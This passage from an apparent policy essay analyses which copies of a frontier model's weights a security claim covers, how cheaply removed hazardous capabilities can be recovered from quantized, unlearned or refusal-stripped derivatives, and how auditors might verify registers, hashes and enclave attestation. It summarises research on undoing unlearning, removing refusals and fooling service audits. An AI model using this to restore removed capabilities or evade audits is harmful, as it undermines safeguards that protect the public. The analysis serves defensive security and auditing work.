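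Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. In the earlier ruler example, 4-bit rounding erased the small change that unlearning had made to a weight. At 8 bits the marks would be only about 0.0028 apart, so the old and new values would round to different marks and the change would survive. Zhang and colleagues worked with news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and the percentages may not be the same for virology. But quantization is about the easiest thing anyone can do to a model, so where it undoes unlearning, recovering the capability takes almost no effort.

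The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, warns in a report on its members' safeguards that unlearning may be reversible "with relatively modest effort".

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that test scores cannot be used to judge how easily a lost capability can be recovered. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text, so they would have scored the same on any capability test. But when both were then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same pattern appeared when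 the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

### What makes recovery more expensive?

The most thorough attempt to make capabilities harder to recover is to remove hazardous text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. They then trained the filtered models on the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of this material than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, which developers add after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

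Each 10,000-step attempt took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which costs only about $85 at the price assumed above. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can afford thousands more, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP project, which produced their attack data and test questions, cost more than $200,000, and its material is fairly harmless by design. Dangerous material could be much harder to assemble.

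However, a thief who started from a public model with the same gap in its knowledge would have to buy the same data. The expense then raises both costs in the formula equally and doesn't change the head start. Similarly, the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, but a good public model can use the same passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as one trained on unfiltered text with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a ratio of about 30. These ratios measure how much the models failed to learn, not how hard it would be to teach them afterwards. The paper also reports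 that token filtering resisted fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports good resistance too, for a method that confines unwanted knowledge to particular weights during training so that the developer can later remove those weights.

All of these methods have to be in place during training, so they come too late for a developer that already has a dangerous original. Lee and colleagues offer an option for that developer. They made a model unlearn a skill, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student relearned the skill far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A variant that needs less compute damages the unlearned model's weights and repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched the model trained on filtered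 data while using 60–80% of the compute of full retraining.

That is still very expensive for a frontier model, but a developer already planning to distil a small student could add the unlearning step at little extra cost. Lee and colleagues' main experiments used models of 100 million parameters and up to 500 steps of relearning. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, with hazard-related questions, the gains were smaller and the model lost almost 5% on MMLU, possibly because the team could run only a short distillation. The teacher also has to have unlearned the material first, because refusals alone are not enough, as Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemical-weapons experiment showed.

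In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, cast doubt on the filtering result as well. They made a cheap change to the *Deep Ignorance* models' weights that leaves every answer the same, then retrained the models for 293 steps. All the accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on the retraining questions | Accuracy on other questions |
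|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, after an opposite change | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With the change, the filtered model caught up on the questions in its retraining data. The opposite change made the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one, even though nobody had removed anything from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was an artefact of how the weights were written down.

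That conclusion is slightly too strong. On questions outside the retraining data, the filtered model recovered only about 60% of its deficit, and three runs of 293 steps are a small sample next to the original study's 10,000 steps. But the mathematical argument doesn't depend on these runs. Two models can contain the same information and give the same answers, yet relearn at very different speeds. A developer that has removed knowledge from a model therefore can't assume that relearning it will be slow, nor can it treat slow relearning as proof that the knowledge is gone.

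### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a recovery-cost measurement on a frontier developer's model. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The study looked for the highest score reachable on a roughly fixed budget, so it does not give the lowest cost of reaching a set score, which is what the recovery-cost test requires.

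The team removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability, then trained it further in biology and cyberattacks. They compared the altered model with o3, an OpenAI model with secret weights that the company rated below its High threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others, but it did about as well as o3 on average on a set of outside biology tests. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles.

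If o3 had been the protected original, the answer would have depended on the hazard area and the performance gap allowed. A seven-figure budget would have brought gpt-oss roughly level with o3 on the outside tests in biology, but would not have been enough in cybersecurity.

OpenAI also tested open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports. But the team did not give these rivals the same dangerous training, and it acknowledged that it therefore underestimated what they could do. This makes the extra risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was. A fair measurement of a model's head start requires the same effort on the model and its rivals.

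Wallace and colleagues say a real attacker might do better than they did, because their own training data was small and patchy, their supporting software was simple, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported tests like theirs before release.

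### Can anyone find the least cost?

Recovery cost is the lowest cost of any possible method, including methods nobody has thought of. A team that restores a derivative for $1 million therefore shows that the recovery cost is at most $1 million, while a team that spends $1 million and fails shows only that the methods it tried failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling their own attacks a lower bound on the worst case. Casper and colleagues found the problem throughout the field. Inventors of defences often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

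This matters a lot for derivatives that seem expensive to restore, because the head start is the difference between two uncertain numbers. The second derivative in the earlier example had a head start of $2 million. If someone finds a method that cuts its recovery cost by a quarter, from $18 million to $13.5 million, but doesn't help with public models, the head start more than triples to $6.5 million.

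A developer can partly address this problem by having one team apply the same methods to the derivative and to the best public models, so that some of the team's failings affect both numbers. It can then add a safety margin, for example by assuming that the derivative's true recovery cost is half the measured one. The second derivative's head start is then 20 − 9 = $11 million, which is above the $3 million limit, so it stays covered. With this margin, the rule exempts far fewer files, which is reasonable when the evidence is a failed attempt at recovery.

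A developer can justify an exemption more firmly by improving a public model than by trying to restore the derivative. If its team brings a public model up to the original's level for $2 million, no derivative's head start can be worth more than $2 million, however cheaply the derivative can be restored. The team has already shown that $2 million is enough, so a method it missed could lower that limit but not raise it.

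Costs also change over time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open models tend to trail the secret frontier by only several months. Better public models shrink every head start, while better recovery methods can enlarge some of them. Suppose that a year later the public route costs $5 million, but a new method restores the second derivative for $1 million. That derivative's head start has doubled to $4 million, even though both costs have fallen. A thief can also keep a stolen file until a suitable method appears.

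Each result should therefore carry a date and expire. Six months would be sensible, with an earlier re-test whenever a much stronger public model or a new recovery method comes out. Re-tests also need to be comparable, but studies of tampering have used different attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tools and uses it to run nine attacks on 21 open models. A developer could run a standard set like this each time and add any new attacks.

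The third difficulty is that cost depends on who is paying. A state laboratory may already have the chips, the experts and the hazardous data. A small group with $1 million could afford to restore the first derivative for $0.2 million, but not to restore the second derivative or take the public route. The second derivative's $2 million head start is therefore worth nothing to that group, and a state may value it less than the months a theft would save.

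No single figure can cover all of these attackers, so the developer should name the ones it has in mind, most obviously those its security level is supposed to stop. For each, it would report what they could restore with their budget and how long that would take. Casper and colleagues doubt that safeguards built into a model can impose meaningful barriers, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If they are right, nearly every unlearned copy of a dangerous original gives a large head start to any attacker the developer names.

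A test that restores the capabilities also leaves the developer with another dangerous model, which it has to guard like the original or delete. OpenAI did not release the altered gpt-oss.

### Where the five derivatives fall

The table assumes that the public route costs $20 million.

| Derivative | Recovery cost | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4-bit copy | Probably close to zero | Nearly $20 million |
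| B: non-refusing variant | Zero | $20 million |
| C: adapter alone, thief lacks the original | About $20 million | About zero |
| C: adapter alone, thief has the original | Not applicable | The cost of making C again |
| D: student | Depends on how it compares with public models | Anything from zero to most of $20 million |
| E: unlearned copy | Probably low, if the developer only fine-tuned it | Probably close to $20 million |

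A and B are easy cases because they can already do what the original does. B also saves the thief from having to remove refusals, but the gpt-oss study suggests that this takes little effort.

A thief could recover the original's capabilities by training D further or by using D to teach a larger public model. D's recovery cost is the cost of the cheaper route, so the developer has to try both before it can say that D offers a thief little.

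C cannot run alone, so it has almost no value to someone who lacks the original. Once a thief has the original, the public route no longer matters, and C is worth whatever it would cost to train again. That might be $100,000 or less for an adapter that removes refusals, but it could be millions for one trained for months with reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. A developer can therefore store C under lighter controls while the original is secure, but should not keep the two where one break-in would reach both. If the original leaks, C needs stronger protection the same day.

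The recovery test is most useful for E. Neither documented descent, which covers E, nor a hazard evaluation, which clears it for biology, measures how hard the removed knowledge is to restore. The recovery test does, so it separates an E whose knowledge returns after a few hundred questions from one that would take a thief nearly as much work as a public model would. On present evidence, an E made only by fine-tuning is the first kind and should stay under the original's controls. To get an exemption for biology, the developer would probably have to rebuild the model, for example by distilling E into a student with fresh weights, and then try hard to restore the knowledge. The developer would also have to repeat the attempt on every 4-bit copy of the rebuilt model, since rounding alone might undo the unlearning.

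## Can an outsider check which copies a security claim covers?

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter original, here called model M, announces, "Access to the weights of model M is limited to 50 people." This can be true even if more than 50 people could steal what M can do, but a customer or regulator would probably conclude that only those 50 could.

### How a true claim can leave copies out

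Say the claim refers to the 16-bit file, and exactly 50 people can read it. The company also stores four of the derivatives from the running example:

| File | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| A: 4-bit copy that answers customers | 120 engineers, 30 of them among the 50 |
| B: non-refusing test variant | 30 testers, 20 of them among the 50 |
| C: adapter that removes refusals | 600 staff, through a shared drive |
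| D: internal student | 400 researchers |

A can do nearly everything that M can, and B can do all of it. If no engineer is also a tester, 50 + 90 + 10 = 150 people can copy a model about as dangerous as M. C adds nobody to this number because it cannot run alone, though it would save a thief some work. D adds as many as 400 people if it is dangerous on its own, and none if public models are just as good. Since the company serves customers with A, the 16-bit file may be in an archive, and the claim would then cover the copy that the company uses least.

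The words "access" and "people" are also vague. An engineer who cannot open M's file may still be able to start a job that fine-tunes M and saves the result elsewhere. Software also reads weights, including AI agents that work with an employee's permissions. The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to authorise "only required software and persons" and to recheck the authorisations at least every six months.

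An auditor can make the same mistake as the customer by examining a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and treating the result as true of the whole company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their list of what else a developer may have includes internal research models, preview builds for partners, and custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls. Those custom weights are outside the developer's own buildings, so a count of the developer's staff could miss everyone who can access them.

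### What would an auditor need?

Each of the three tests calls for a different kind of access:

| Test | What the auditor needs | Main cost | What the developer reveals | New exposure of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Training records, an inventory of files, and scans of storage | Record-keeping and staff time | Research plans, in outline | Little, though a thief could use the inventory as a map |
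| Capability equivalence | Permission to run hazard evaluations, including on versions that don't refuse | Weeks of expert work per model | Abilities of unreleased models | Outsiders can question a dangerous model but need not hold its file |
| Recovery cost | The right to retrain a copy | Computing, hazardous data and skilled labour | Training methods and architecture | A new dangerous model each time the attempt succeeds |

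If the auditor fully tested every derivative, the evaluations would take longest. The EU's Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks. At that rate, one team would need 240 working days, about a year, to evaluate twelve derivatives. The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to protect the weights against the risks that this access creates. The auditor also needs to keep its questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them.

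The recovery test does not require the weights to leave the developer's servers. The auditor can write the training program, have the developer run it there, and receive only the scores. But the auditor then has to trust that the developer ran the program as written, or send someone to watch.

Checking the records is relatively easy unless the auditor must also confirm that they are complete. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system, mostly through the developer's interface, and cannot detect undisclosed systems or training runs. At level 2, over several months, the auditor also sees samples of logs and records of how the company used its computing. The auditor gets full access to all models and detailed logs only at level 3, along with automated tools that look for undisclosed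 training. The shared-parameter test therefore requires more access to the rest of the company than any other test, even though it requires the least access to M itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if large investments began soon.

### Registers and hashes

A register is a list of every file of weights, with each file's location, its parent and the process that made it. Hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier, let an auditor check such a list without seeing any weights:

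1. The developer computes a hash of each file and enters it in the register.
2. It gives the auditor a hash of the whole register, so it cannot quietly change the list later.
3. Months afterwards, the auditor picks some entries at random and watches the developer hash those files again.
4. If the new hashes match, the files have not changed.

Hashing a 2 TB file at 1 GB per second takes about 33 minutes. The check provides strong evidence about the files on the list but none about other files. If an engineer copied B to a test server and did not record the copy, the auditor could check every entry without finding it.

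To find unlisted copies, the auditor has to search the company's storage. If three of the company's 1,000 servers hold an unlisted copy and the auditor inspects 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 27%. Reaching 95% takes about 630 servers. An automatic scan of all 1,000 for large files is more sensible, but it would miss a small adapter and any copy on a machine that the company left out of the scan.

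Different hashes can also mislead an auditor, because two files can contain the same blocks of weights in a different order. Patodiya rebuilt five compressed public files from their original weights, then compared each rebuild with the public file by hashing the blocks in the order they appeared. All five rebuilds failed this check but matched under a second one that ignored the order. A register should therefore contain a hash for each block of weights as well as one for the whole file.

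The same experiment suggests a way to confirm a file's parent. If the register lists A as a 4-bit copy of M made with a particular program and settings, the developer can repeat the conversion while the auditor watches and compare hashes. This works best for quantization, which is often exactly repeatable. Repeating a long fine-tuning run would take far more compute and might not reproduce every number, so the auditor would have to rely on logs or run a weight-based ancestry test on the developer's own machines.

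### Hardware attestation

A register shows which files exist, but an outsider may also want to know which file is running. Some processors can isolate a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves to test a secret model with secret questions:

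1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The chip measures the image and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with the published one.
3. The developer sends the model's weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
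5. It issues a signed statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the score, and adds the statement to a public log.

Customers can later check that the model answering them, also in an enclave, has the hash in the log.

In an optional first stage, the developer loads M, the enclave quantizes it, and the signed statement records both files' hashes and that the quantized file came from M. An outsider then has proof that one came from the other without seeing either file. Schnabl and colleagues expect that the same stage could cover fine-tuning.

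They also intend developers to test the 4-bit copy and treat the result as a valid approximation for the full model, which is risky for hazard evaluations. In their trial, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, while the 16-bit model on a GPU scored 58.9%. The setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. A developer that audited only the weaker copy could report too low a score for M.

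The prototype was slow because its enclaves ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave, and Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable GPUs to bring the extra cost down to about five times. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with enclave protection switched on, which slowed its output by under 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. But Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPU enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, and even the 0.5 TB copy of M would need more than one.

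Attestation also requires trusting the chip's maker. It covers only the machine that produces the statement, so even if the copy of A in the public service is attested, any number of unprotected copies could exist elsewhere.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the model services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in September 2026 and found that none offered attested answers. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists, and estimates that the method is two to three years from deployment. The three services that reported evaluation results did not sign them.

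### Comparing a service's answers with the reference weights

Without attestation, an outsider can still look for signs in a service's answers that it is running a different copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the weights. The samples came from 25 prompts, each an unfinished Wikipedia passage, with about ten continuations per prompt from each source, each up to 50 tokens long.

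For any two continuations of the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. Write W₁ for the average count between two answers from the reference, W₂ for the average between two answers from the service, and X for the average between one of each. The distance between the two sources is

D = W₁ + W₂ − 2X

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other about as much as answers from the same source do, so D is close to zero. Suppose answers from the same source agree at 6 positions on average and answers from different sources agree at 5. Then D = 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. To judge whether 2 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups, much as the ancestry tests shuffle hidden units, and conclude that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 2 or more.

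Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against a range of changes, including quantization and hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after the model had trained on 1,000 examples just once, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were encyclopedia text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for under $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two of the 31 would fail by chance, so most of the 11 differences were probably real.

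Cai and colleagues later found the method much less reliable against compressed copies. For smaller models, it usually flagged 8-bit copies about as often as it wrongly flagged the original, and never more than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but was no better than chance when a service sent only 20% of requests to the 8-bit copy and the rest to the original. Classifiers that had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy scored around 50%, the same as guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit copy. A dishonest service could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Different serving software can change the answers of identical weights, so an honest service could fail the test.

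Token probabilities are better evidence than text because small changes to the weights affect them. To use them, the tester needs a service that reveals the probabilities, or at least a reference model to compute them. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that uses a local copy of a reference model. The tester collects one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks where the service's tokens rank among the local model's probabilities.

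Newer text-based tests catch more substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where its right answers and repeated mistakes form a fingerprint. The test detected all 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 controls. In simulations, it still detected 95% of cases when only 15% of requests went to the substitute. A 4-bit copy would probably be harder to catch this way, since it shares many of the original's mistakes.

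*API-TAIL* (2026) also often misses close relatives. In one setting, when 10% of requests went to the previous release of the same model, the test detected the substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400. In another setting, its detection rate never exceeded 7%.

These tests were designed for customers who suspect that they are paying for one model and getting another, and they help only a little with the 50-person claim. An outsider has no reference weights for a secret model, so the comparison needs either the developer's cooperation or older answers from the same service. Older answers can show only that something changed. Outsiders can't question B and D, because neither has a public service. At most, an outsider could learn that the service runs a file other than M, such as A. That would still help the auditor, who could then ask who has access to that file.

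### A better claim

The developer could replace its one-line claim with something like this:

> On 1 December 2026, 180 people and 12 automated services could read or copy the weights of model M or a covered derivative, or start a training job on them. Under our documented-descent test, a derivative is any file of weights written by a job that loaded M or another derivative. This includes quantized, pruned, merged and fine-tuned copies, non-refusing and unlearned variants, and adapters. We also include every model that we trained on M's outputs. We cover all derivatives by default, and release one from coverage only if it scores below our danger threshold in every hazard area and a team that tried to raise its abilities did little better than with the best public model. A release lasts six months. Our register of 1 December lists M and four derivatives. We have released one of the four, a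 student model. An outside auditor compared the register with our job logs and a scan of our storage.

The 180 people are the earlier 150 plus 30 who, we suppose, can start training jobs but can't read the files. To make the claim true, the developer has to move C from the shared drive to a restricted server away from M. It also has to test D before 400 researchers can keep using it freely.

The new claim looks worse than the old one because the number has more than tripled, even though the company's security has improved. A rival that still counts only its 16-bit file could advertise 50 and appear safer. Developers therefore have little reason to adopt the fuller wording on their own, so a regulator, insurer or large customer would have to ask all of them for the same count.

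### Cost, delay and disclosure

The register itself should be cheap, because logging can be automatic, and only files that the developer wants to release need the expensive tests.

Researchers may object more strongly, because they make many short-lived copies, and having to fill in a form for each would slow them down or tempt them to skip the form. Automatic logging avoids the form, and a new copy needs no approval as long as it stays on the servers where the original already is. But a researcher who wants to work with a small derivative on an ordinary machine still has to wait for the release tests, and that delay matters on a fast-moving project.

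Publishing the full register would reveal to competitors what the company is working on and to thieves which copy is least protected. The public needs only the definition, the totals and the date. The developer can publish these with a hash of the full register and show the register itself to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar split for audit reports, with a redacted version for outsiders and the full text for the board and, in some cases, regulators.

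None of this would stop a developer that set out to hide a copy. To address that risk, Brundage and colleagues propose unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures are part of their fourth level, which they do not expect before late 2027.

### Does anyone do this now?

Parts of the better claim already exist. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code commit to keeping the internal register of weight copies described earlier. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models, but their copies matter most here. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template any developer can adapt, has a similar line about tracking all copies of weights "across all devices and locations".

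The Code's register is for the company's own use, so a customer cannot check a public claim against it. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. Outside auditing has started with the tests of individual systems that Brundage and colleagues place at level 1. An auditor at that level can report on a derivative that the developer hands over, but has to take the developer's word that there are no others.
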